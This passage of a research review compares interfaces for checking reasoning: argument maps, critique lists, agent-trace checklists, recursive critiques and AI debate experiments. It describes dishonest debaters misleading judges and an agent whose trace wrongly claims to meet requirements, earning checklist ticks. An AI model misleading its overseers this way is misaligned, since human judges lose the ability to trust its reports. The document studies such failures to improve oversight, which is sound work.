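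### The work of putting a post in its place

Posting to the Deliberatorium takes more work than replying on a forum, because users first have to divide their contribution into points, check whether somebody has already made them, and find the right branch for each.

In the first large trial, 220 master's students in Naples spent three weeks discussing what use Italy should make of biofuels and wrote nearly 2,000 posts. According to Klein's account on the website Management Innovation eXchange, about two thirds of posts had the right structure at first, and about 85% did by the end. Most of the rest needed only a simple fix, such as relabelling an "idea" as a "pro". Experts judged the finished map comprehensive and well organised, but the trial had no comparison group.

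Readers of Klein's account were concerned about the effort it takes to find where a post belongs on the map. Cristiano Faria, who worked on the Brazilian House of Representatives' online consultation project, thought having to search the map might discourage people who didn't know the subject well. Faria also noted that some people want to describe their own experience, which doesn't fit neatly into a map of arguments. Another reader pointed out that the search takes longer as the map grows. Klein had already tried software that suggested where a post should go, but switched it off because its suggestions weren't good enough. By 2025 Klein thought newer language technology could do most of the duplicate detection.

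Moderators do some of the work. Klein reports that two part-time moderators were enough for the Naples students. *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation* (2010), a field study, found that keeping a map well organised took substantial moderation. The map's users also did much of their talking outside it, possibly because the format interrupted normal conversation. In the Italian party experiment, two of the researchers managed a team of ten moderators, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation.

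A judge who receives a finished map avoids this work, but someone else has to do it, and their mistakes can mislead the judge. If 85% of posts are correctly structured, a dispute with twenty statements will have three errors on average. Some are harmless, but if the mapmaker puts an objection under the wrong claim, the judge may dismiss it as irrelevant. Reading plain text, the judge would have had to work out which claim the objection addressed, and might have got it right. A map made by one of the debaters is riskier, because the debater could misplace the opponent's best objection on purpose.

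### Pro and con lists, claim trees and notes under posts

Simpler designs, such as lists of pros and cons, require less of their users because almost anyone can decide whether a point is a pro or a con. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes ConsiderIt, a tool by Travis Kriplean and colleagues that combines such lists with a slider on which people mark their position, and lets them rank the arguments.

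A plain list of pros and cons resembles a block layout with the blocks side by side. In the library dispute, both claims about the floor would go in one column and both objections in the other, and nothing would show which objection answers which claim. The replies fit badly, because "An engineer tested the floor after that work" is a pro only because it defeats a con. Ranking could further separate claims from their objections, since the strongest pro and the strongest con may be about different things.

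A slider can record whether someone's opinion moved after reading the lists, but this shows whether the opinion became more accurate only if the question has a known answer. An experimenter could give people factual questions, show the same points as two lists or as matched pairs, and count how many sliders ended on the correct side.

On Kialo, a debate website, every claim can have its own pros and cons. The main thesis is at the top, with supporting claims on one side and opposing claims on the other. Selecting a claim shows the arguments for and against it, so each objection appears directly below its target, separate from the rest of the debate.

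However, replies further down may stay hidden. Someone who opened the first library claim would see the objection about the stairwell but might not open it to find the engineer's test. They would then be like the judge who chose Alaska after hearing about the passport problem but not its solution. If the last reply settles the debate, it would be safer to show the whole branch at once, or at least to mark which objections have replies. A test of this design would need to record which branches people open as well as their verdicts.

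Newer platforms combine maps with AI. In Turkstra and colleagues' ArgsBase, a person discusses a topic with several language models while another model summarises the conversation and maps its arguments in a side panel. All twelve people who tried it said it helped them consider several perspectives. They also found the map easy to follow, although one found the other parts of the panel easier to understand. These are impressions of usability from a study that had no comparison group and did not check whether anyone reached a better conclusion.

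Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches corrections to individual posts. Users write the notes, and a note becomes visible to everyone only after enough contributors who have tended to disagree with one another rate it helpful. It then appears under the post with no matching space for the poster to answer, so readers of the main feed see a claim and an objection but no reply.

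Community Notes places each note under its post, much like the label beside a headline in the fact-checking experiments. That position did not work best in either study. But the rating system also filters the notes, and a judge reading raw critiques from an AI model has no such filter. Even if Community Notes improves readers' beliefs, the benefit could come from the filter, the position or both. Counting reposts before and after a note appears wouldn't settle this, because people may stop sharing a post out of embarrassment while still believing it. A better test would show the same approved notes to two groups, under each post for one group and on a separate page for the other, and ask both which posts are true. Adding some mistaken notes would show whether the closer position helps people reject bad corrections as well as accept good ones.

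## Interfaces that help people check AI reasoning and critiques

A judge often has to check an AI model's rationale, its explanation of how it reached an answer, with no opponent to point out mistakes, much as in consultancy. Researchers have tried to make this easier by drawing the rationale as a graph, revealing it one step at a time or adding critiques from a second model. These studies usually asked people to decide whether the AI was right, unlike most of the classroom research on maps.

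### The same reasoning as text and as a map

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) compared text and argument maps that contained the same reasoning. For each puzzle, GPT-5.4 produced an argument map and then turned it into text. Coloured lines in the map showed which statements supported or opposed others. Each box held a few keywords, and participants could hover over it to read the full sentence. They could also fold away whole branches. The text had headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot answer.

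Of the 204 participants, 107 solved verbal puzzles, such as using clues to put seven objects in order. The other 97 solved visual puzzles, in which they picked the panel that completed a pattern of shapes. Each person saw only one format. For each of fifteen puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the rationale, and then kept or changed their answer. Five of the rationales supported a wrong answer.

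The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when people had the map instead of the text. The figures marked "about" are calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| Outcome | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong rationale | −19.9 | about +11 |
| Rejected a wrong rationale and found the right answer | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a correct rationale | about +4 | +18.6 |
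| Accepted correct rationales and rejected wrong ones | +5.7 | −16.5 |

The map helped people reject wrong reasoning on hard verbal puzzles but made no clear difference on easy ones. Each participant saw only four wrong rationales among the hard puzzles, so a 20-point drop means about 0.8 fewer mistakes per person. The overall improvement of 5.7 points was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), partly because the map seems to have made people a little more likely to reject correct rationales too.

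That side effect would matter more with a more reliable model. In the study, four of the ten hard rationales were wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time and people reacted to the map in the same way, then in 1,000 cases the map would stop them from following about 20 wrong rationales but lead them to reject about 34 correct ones. The estimate of extra rejections is imprecise and the true figure could be zero, but a format that does well in a study where the model is often wrong may do worse with a model that rarely makes mistakes.

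Wang and colleagues think the map did so badly on visual puzzles because people had to keep the picture in mind while working through a separate, abstract diagram. Participants who had the map asked for highlights on the picture itself, as did over a quarter of those who had the text.

The kind of mistake may also matter. Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 rationales for wrong answers. In half of them, the evidence was correct but a conclusion didn't follow from it, mostly in verbal puzzles. In 43%, the evidence was false, especially in visual puzzles. A line between two boxes helps the reader check whether one statement follows from another, but not whether a box describes the picture correctly. If this explanation is right, a map of the library dispute could help a judge see that the engineer's test answers the objection about the stairwell, but not whether the test took place.

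Participants gave higher ratings to the format that served them worse. On verbal puzzles, map users were 0.76 points less satisfied than text users on a seven-point scale and found the task more demanding. On visual puzzles, map users were 0.74 points more satisfied, found the rationales more helpful, and spent less time on each puzzle (28 seconds, compared with 37 for text users). Wang and colleagues suspect that the tidy diagram gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking.

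The map's effect also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. With the map, those who enjoy it more showed a larger drop in following wrong rationales, but also a larger rise in rejecting correct ones. Part of the map's effect may therefore have been to make these people more suspicious in general.

Graphionale leaves open whether an objection works better beside its target, because Wang and colleagues did not vary the position of objections separately. Most of the objections were steps in the AI's own argument that ruled out other answers, for instance by noting that some choices lacked the required four triangles, and nobody challenged the AI's conclusion. The text version was not a block layout, since it kept these objections in the flow of the argument and marked them with words such as "however". The formats also differed in their keywords, colours, folding branches and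 visible links, any of which could have contributed to the results.

### Graphs, colours and step buttons

An earlier experiment makes it easier to separate the graph's effect from that of the other features. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked worked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, judged whether each was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

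| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The graph beat plain text by 12 points, but the two formats differed in much more than layout. Like the other two interactive formats, the graph had a panel beside the solution with the problem and a short summary, used the same colour for a quantity wherever it appeared, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

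The interactive text had all these features without a graph, and it accounts for 7 of the 12 points. The other 5 points are the difference between the graph and the interactive text, which was not significant. So most of the measured gain came from features that a designer could add to ordinary text. The experiment doesn't isolate which of them helped, because no group had the colours without the buttons or the summary without the colours. In Dwyer and colleagues' classroom comparison of maps with indented outlines, most of the benefit also seemed to come without boxes and arrows.

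Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, which is better than the average for any format. A format could therefore raise the score just by making people suspicious. The results for naming the faulty step are more convincing, because a suspicious student would still have to find the faulty step among four to seven. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides very little information about false alarms.

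Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and response times. Three different sets of measurements are unlikely to produce the same number, so at least two are probably copying errors. This matters most for response times, because no two formats differed significantly on them. The separate comparisons with plain text do support the gains in accuracy.

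Every graph in this experiment showed a chain of calculations running from left to right to a result, and none contained an argument against the solution. The finding is encouraging for anyone designing a page where a judge checks a single line of reasoning, but it is only indirect evidence about how to lay out a dispute.

### Checking what an agent did

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, produce much longer records, called traces. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people check these traces. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which can search websites, fill in forms and run code.

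The existing display listed the agent's steps, with a summary after each group of actions and screenshots alongside. The steps and summaries came from the same agent, so alternating them did not make the layout interleaved.

In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once and missed small mistakes that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

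Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of it by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A checklist showed which requirements the answer met and listed the assumptions behind it. In the second study, participants used each design to judge two wrong answers and one correct one:

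| Design | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist looks best, but people used each design on a different set of three tasks, and some tasks may have been easier than others. People also took longest with the checklist and looked at the original trace more often.

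Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that a plan is sensible, but the mistake may be in how the agent carried out one step. If the agent opens the right page on the right website, the flowchart looks the same whether or not the agent reads the page properly. But participants also found it hard to judge an answer when they couldn't see how the agent had reached it.

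For the final study, the researchers therefore attached the checklist to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

Accuracy barely changed. Participants gave 35 right verdicts out of 48 with the old display (72.9%) and 37 out of 48 with the new one (77.1%). The paper's averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24, and that the two extra right verdicts came from accepting more correct answers.

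The new display seemed to make people faster and more confident. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, although a difference of this size could easily be chance in such a small study. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. That difference is also uncertain, but if it is real, the new display made calibration worse in the cases where overconfidence does the most harm.

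The checklist may have caused this, because its ticks were based on the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. This put the agent's mistakes in the most visible part of the page and made them look settled. An argument map drawn by one of the debaters would carry a similar risk.

The assumptions were more like objections, because each pointed to a place where the answer could have been different. If a note beside the aquarium price had said that the agent assumed the family lived outside the state, people would have known exactly what to question. Participants liked these notes in both studies, and in the second study two of them used the notes to find errors. But the agent still writes the list of assumptions, and two participants worried that a short list meant something was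 missing.

### Critiques from a second model

A separate critic can challenge the answer instead of summarising it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of short summaries, at a time when language models were far weaker than they are now. Participants read a summary of one aspect of a long text and wrote down as many flaws as they could find. Some also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by the model's predictions of how helpful each would be, and could click a button to copy a critique into their own answer and edit it.

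Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted to mislead readers. Participants found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. Having the model's critiques to copy from didn't seem to make participants much less careful, since the writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of participants' critiques valid when participants had help and 73% when they did not.

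The list also lowered people's opinion of ordinary summaries written by the model. Participants with the list found something to criticise in 78% of cases, up from 54% without it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues had no correct rating to compare these with, so the lower scores could reflect either better judgement or a longer list of complaints.

People who find more flaws don't necessarily reach better verdicts. Saunders and colleagues first asked people to choose the better of two answers, using the majority view of five people as the correct verdict. Critiques written by humans improved people's choices significantly, but the model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been noise. The researchers switched to counting flaws because the comparison task needed much more data.

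By 2024 OpenAI had a stronger critic for code, called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it to write critiques that usually contained several quotes from the code, each with a comment. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. When they worked with CriticGPT, its comments were already in their answer box, and they could keep, edit or delete them or add their own.

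Other reviewers then judged whether each finished critique covered all the serious problems, whether it mentioned a particular known bug, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. They also rated how helpful it was overall. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than people working alone, but it also invented more. People who started from its comments wrote more complete critiques than people without help, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

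These ratings measure the quality of a critique, and McAleese and colleagues only assumed that better critiques would lead to better decisions about the code. In another test, they took answers that a first reviewer had called flawless but in which CriticGPT had found a problem. Reviewers who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who looked at supposedly flawless answers without a critique rated only 6% as similarly poor. This gap doesn't show how much reading a critique helps, because only the first group was limited to answers in which CriticGPT had found a problem.

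### Comments beside a passage or in a list

Comparing the two OpenAI studies doesn't isolate the effect of layout. The 2022 critiques appeared in a list and the 2024 comments came with quotations, but the models, tasks and measures also differed. A small side experiment by Saunders and colleagues comes closer to testing layout. They trained the critic to support each critique with quotations from the summary or the source text. Clicking on a critique highlighted its quotations, and buttons took the reader to them.

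The links had no effect on the number of flaws people found, but saved them almost a minute. In the main version of the task, people took about six minutes per summary. A much simpler method, which highlighted the longest run of words that a critique shared with the text, saved almost as much time. Connecting critiques to their passages therefore seems to have spared people some searching. The critiques stayed in a list throughout, so the study didn't test comments printed beside the passage. It also didn't measure whether the links helped people reject bad critiques.

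Some criticisms have no obvious place beside the answer. Most of the model's critiques in the 2022 study were about something missing from the summary, which leaves no sentence for a margin comment to mark. The comment could be attached to the source text instead. When Saunders and colleagues collected critiques for training, they tried asking people who reported missing content to highlight the relevant part of the source. McAleese and colleagues mention a related problem with code, where a complex bug may involve many lines and be hard to attribute to any one of them.

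The same difficulty came up when Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence, and when users of Magentic-UI wanted to know what the agent had failed to find. A page that shows only comments beside passages could steer critics and judges towards local mistakes, such as a wrong date, and away from gaps in the argument as a whole. A sensible design might put specific objections next to their targets and keep a separate space for pointing out omissions. The test suggested earlier for Community Notes, which includes some wrong critiques, could compare this design with one that lists all critiques at the end.

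### Critiques of critiques

A critique may itself be wrong, so someone has to check it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking gets easier at each level of critique. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. For a "critique", participants compared two people's answers to a multiple-choice question and then gave their own answer. For a critique of critiques, they compared two of these comparisons and could also see the original answers.

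The judge could reject both earlier answers, which a judge in a standard debate can't do. No one had to defend a particular side.

Each extra level of critique takes more work, because two answers and two critiques must exist before anyone can compare the critiques. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared a critique of critiques with a majority vote among five people who had answered directly. Both involve five pieces of work. They compared ordinary critiques with a similar vote.

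| Task and measure | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, one person | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths, equal effort | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| English reading, one person | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| English reading, equal effort | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Civil service exam, one person | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| Civil service exam, equal effort | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

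In maths, critiques of critiques were 24 points more accurate than direct answers, but only 9 points more accurate at equal effort. In English reading and the civil service exam, adding this second level of critique gained almost nothing over a vote among ordinary critiques. Both differences were smaller than one question, which is worth about 1.6 points because each task had 64 questions. A third level raised accuracy to 93.8% in maths and 67.2% in English. At equal effort, it was ahead of the second level by about 3 and 4 points, or two to three questions.

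Maths may benefit most because a critique can show exactly where two solutions diverge, so the next judge needs to check only that step. This advantage disappears if both critiques miss the same mistake, and the judge may then be less likely to look for it than someone starting from scratch. People had more to read at the higher levels but took about the same time as at the lower ones, or less. They may have found the work easier, as Wen and colleagues suggest, or skipped some of the earlier material.

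The pattern was less consistent when people judged AI models that outperformed them. On harder maths questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time and the model Qwen2.5-72B 63% of the time. People who compared two of the model's answers reached 69%, and those who compared two of its critiques reached 70%, but accuracy fell to 66% at the third level. On a difficult English test with the same model, accuracy at the three levels was 67%, 64% and 72%. Most of the benefit came from showing people the model's answers, and further levels did not always help.

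Wen and colleagues also had AI models judge their own work, with weak results. On difficult questions, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, was right 98% of the time when both answers it read were correct, 1% of the time when both were wrong, and 56% of the time when they disagreed. It mostly followed whatever the two answers agreed on and did little better than guessing when they differed. Stronger models may do better, but a judge that treats agreement as proof will miss any mistake that both answers contain.

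By the third level, a judge has to consider the question and six earlier texts, any of which may refer to any other. Layout should matter most at this level, but Wen and colleagues used only one format. If judges were losing track of what each critique was about, a better layout might reduce the drop at the third level.

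## People judging AI debates

A debate, unlike a list of critiques, lets an opponent reply to objections, and the judge has to decide whether each reply answers the objection. The first experiments used human debaters as stand-ins for AI models that researchers expected to become better at arguing.

### Where free-text debates broke down

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had one expert honestly defend the correct answer to a question while another defended a worse answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how these debates went wrong. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

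At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, so each statement came directly after the one it was supposed to answer. These debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones, so an objection wasn't always followed by a reply. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

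The dishonest debater could also control how the judge saw the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this account than when they gave their own. The team also worried that speaking first or last might give one side an advantage.

The team replaced the free-text format with a stricter procedure:

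1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument made of two to four claims. The arguments appear in two columns.
2. Both simultaneously object to particular claims, or to the way the other argument fits together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the process repeats.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

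Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest claim that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. After an objection, the debate moves to the claim that five of them are no greater than 10, and then to the claim that two lie between 5 and 10. The judge can settle the dispute by checking that 7 is the only prime in that range.

This narrows the judge's focus more than an interleaved layout, which places every claim beside its rebuttal. The judge concentrates on one claim and one objection, and consults earlier rounds only for context. The columns also give both sides an equal chance to present their own case.

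A claim can become ambiguous when the debate separates it from its context. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when trapped air escapes, so the water spills over. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice when challenged on whether displacement increases, and that it meant the ice and the air when challenged on whether the water spills. Each answer sounded reasonable in its own round, and the contradiction appeared only when someone compared the two.

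The team therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and show the judge its answer. The copy doesn't know what has happened since. This is possible with AI models, but human debaters had to approximate it. Splitting a debate into separate threads of claim and rebuttal risks the same ambiguity, so it would help to show the judge how a debater used a term in other threads.

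The team learned these lessons by trial and error, testing the rules mostly on its own members and changing several things at once, so the work is better evidence of how debates fail than of how much any new rule helps. The team also did not solve the problem of a dishonest debater giving an argument so long or confusing that the honest debater knew it was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. In that case, there is no rebuttal to put beside the claim.

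### Counter-arguments that didn't help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. This didn't make people more accurate, possibly because nobody challenged the arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), therefore added counter-arguments.

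Sixteen judges answered questions about short stories. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could look at the story during that time. They first read two arguments with supporting quotations and gave a verdict. They then read a counter-argument to each, also with quotations, and gave another verdict. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the quotations but no arguments. Judges could also decline to answer, and in some rounds the payments gave them a stronger reason to decline when unsure.

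| Payment rule and step | Correct without arguments | Correct with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reason to abstain, first verdict | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Weak reason to abstain, second verdict | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Strong reason to abstain, first verdict | 63.3% | 60.6% |
| Strong reason to abstain, second verdict | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy at either step. Under the second payment rule, judges' accuracy rose by about four percentage points after they read the counter-arguments, but judges who saw no arguments improved by about three points at the same stage. The extra quotations, or another chance to look at the story, could explain most of the gain.

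Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the counter-arguments and found that 90% of those for the correct answer, and 85% of those for the incorrect one, clearly responded to the opposing argument. But counter-arguments could also be misleading, and nobody replied to them. For example, one argument was that an alien ship was collecting captives for bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is true. The other side's counter-argument was that the context implied them, and the exchange ended there.

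AI judges also gained nothing from a second round in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

### Longer debates that did help

In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The questions came from the same collection as in the 2022 studies, but the judges had to rely on the debaters for what was in the stories. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software had checked. The judge's page showed the transcript on one side and both debaters' quotations on the other, in the order in which they appeared in the story, to help the judge see how they fitted together.

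It would be easy to conclude that back-and-forth exchange is what made debate work, but the studies differed in many other ways:

| Feature | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | Up to five minutes per judgement | Only the quotations that debaters chose |
| Comparison condition | Story and quotations without arguments | A single adviser |
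| Length of exchange | One argument and one counter-argument per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average |
| Replies to rebuttals | None | Possible in later rounds |
| Questions from the judge | None | Possible in every round |
| Writers | Freelancers answered arguments from the earlier study | One person argued each side throughout, usually someone with debating experience |
| Judges | 16 freelancers chosen for their accuracy in a pilot | People from a pool of 19 who also acted as debaters |
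| Questions | Hard questions about short stories | Only hard questions that needed more than a sentence or two of the story |
| Form of verdict | A position on a seven-point scale, with an option to abstain | A probability for each answer |
| Reward for accuracy | Money | A place on a leaderboard |
| Layout | Both arguments, then both counter-arguments | Rounds with a speech from each side, plus a list of quotations |

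The first two rows of the table may matter most. The 2022 study tested whether arguments help a judge who can already consult the story, while the 2023 study tested whether an opponent helps a judge who otherwise depends on a single adviser who may be dishonest. Both results could therefore hold for the same judges and the same layout. A fair test of the layout would keep everything else in the table constant.

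The debaters' skill also seems to matter. When GPT-4 wrote the arguments in 2023, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than the human debaters and responded less directly to its opponent.

In 25% of the wrong verdicts in the human debates, the judge had stopped after one round and so had seen no rebuttals, like the participants in the first study from 2022. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round. To know whether stopping early caused the mistakes, we would also need to know how often judges who stopped after one round were right.

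Michael and colleagues analyzed about 24 wrong verdicts and described only one of the debates (4%) as hard to follow. In 38% of the cases, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, which a better layout might have prevented. But in 21%, the honest debater hadn't responded to the other side, so there was no rebuttal for a layout to pair with the claim.

In the later talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael cautions that the result covers only one domain. Newer evidence extends it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one. Carro and colleagues also found a benefit from debate in a 2026 experiment. Both studies support using debate, but neither varied the layout, so they are not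 evidence for any particular layout.

### Six turns in a fixed reading order

The 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues controlled how people read a debate more closely. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. Each debate had six turns:

| Turn | Side | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Describes the case using facts that favour side A |
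| 2 | B | Describes the case using facts that favour side B |
| 3 | A | Accuses one suspect |
| 4 | B | Accuses the other suspect |
| 5 | A | Rebuts side B's accusation |
| 6 | B | Rebuts side A's accusation |

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without seeing the original story. They had to open the six turns in order, and a timer set to 600 words per minute, faster than most people read, stopped them from clicking straight through. They could give a verdict only after the last turn. Because they could go back to earlier turns, the experiment controlled only the order of first reading.

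Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric could sway the judges. For each story, they wrote one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical device, making 68 debates. The devices included returning repeatedly to one opening fact, adding an extra supporting reason, using technical jargon, and committing a logical fallacy such as misrepresenting the opponent. The side accusing the true culprit used the device in half of these versions, and the other side used it in the rest.

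The devices moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Side A won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a device and 49.7% when side B used one. The 8.6-point shift is half of that gap. Estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

This result shows that an opponent's replies don't fully protect a judge from rhetoric. But the size of the effect may be different in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a version only if the device moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and none away. The extra supporting reason also came with its own facts, so a judge who found that side more convincing may have been rational to do so.

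About 30% of the people who read a debate with a rhetorical device correctly identified which side was using it. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but were no more accurate. This is expected, because the side with the device was right half the time. Even participants who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

### An advantage for speaking first, or easier stories?

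Judges in the study were right only slightly more than half the time overall. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, where the figures were 75% and 32%. This difference is the study's most relevant finding for layout, although it was not one of the main hypotheses.

The rhetorical devices seem to have helped the second speaker but not the first. The second speaker won 29% of verdicts in plain debates and 50% when it used a device, while the first speaker won 71% and 67%. Liu and colleagues report that people sided with the device's user more often when that side spoke first, but this seems to reflect the lead the first speaker already had in plain debates. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so these comparisons are uncertain.

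The difficulty with the 63% and 41% figures is that Liu and colleagues never changed the speaking order within a story. The true side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. This balances the number of stories, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from differences between the stories. The following table compares them:

| Story | True side | Judges who were right | AI judges who were right in the plain debate | Website votes for the culprit |
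|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 3 of 6 | 84% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 | 53% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 | 58% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 | 86% |

The human accuracy figures for individual stories appear to cover only the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column shows the culprit's share of "guilty" votes from people who read the full stories on the website 5-Minute Mystery, counting only votes for the two suspects in the debate.

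The true side spoke second in both the briefcase and trophy stories, but accuracy differed by 22 points between them. Differences between stories can therefore be as large as the supposed effect of speaking order. The reported p-value for that effect, below 0.001, is misleading because it is calculated as if each of the 369 judges gave independent evidence about order. The true side spoke first in two of the four stories, and there are only six ways to choose those two. If order made no difference and the choice was random, the true side would speak first in the two easiest stories one time in six.

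The last two columns, however, give some reason to take the order effect seriously, because neither suggests that the stories with the true side second were harder. On the website, the average vote for the culprit was 68% for the two stories in which the true side spoke first and 72% for the two in which it spoke second. The six AI judges gave five right verdicts out of twelve on the first pair and eight out of twelve on the second.

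These comparisons are inconclusive. Website readers had the whole story, whereas debate judges see only selected facts, and debaters can make an easy mystery hard by handling the crucial clue badly. The AI judges may have had an order bias of their own, and twelve verdicts per pair is very few.

An experimenter could test this by swapping the two sides' speeches at each stage and having new judges read every story in both orders, which would cancel out the difference between the stories. The swap would need little or no editing, because the model writing each turn worked from a fixed plan and didn't see the opponent's wording.

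### Why trials and debates might point in opposite directions

In Engel and colleagues' mock trials, the side whose evidence came last did better. These debates seem to favor the first speaker, though that advantage may not be real. Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results.

In the trials with a block layout, the last side presented new evidence. The debate rules barred new evidence in rebuttals, so the last speaker mostly reinterpreted familiar facts. The belief-adjustment model predicts little recency if the last item adds little. Debate judges could also reread earlier turns, but mock jurors could not. These differences could explain why recency was weak in the debates, but not why the first speaker did better.

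The first speaker's description of the case might explain that. A reader who knows nothing about the case first learns about it from one side, in turn 1. Coherence theories predict that this first account can affect how the reader interprets everything after it. This resembles Barnes and colleagues' worry about debaters who control the framework, and the old finding that the defence can benefit from making its opening statement early.

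The distance between claims and rebuttals could also explain the apparent primacy effect. Side A's rebuttal in turn 5 comes directly after the accusation it answers, in turn 4. Side B's rebuttal in turn 6 answers turn 3, so two speeches separate them. If rebuttals work better right after the claims they answer, this format favours the first speaker even though both sides have the same number of turns.

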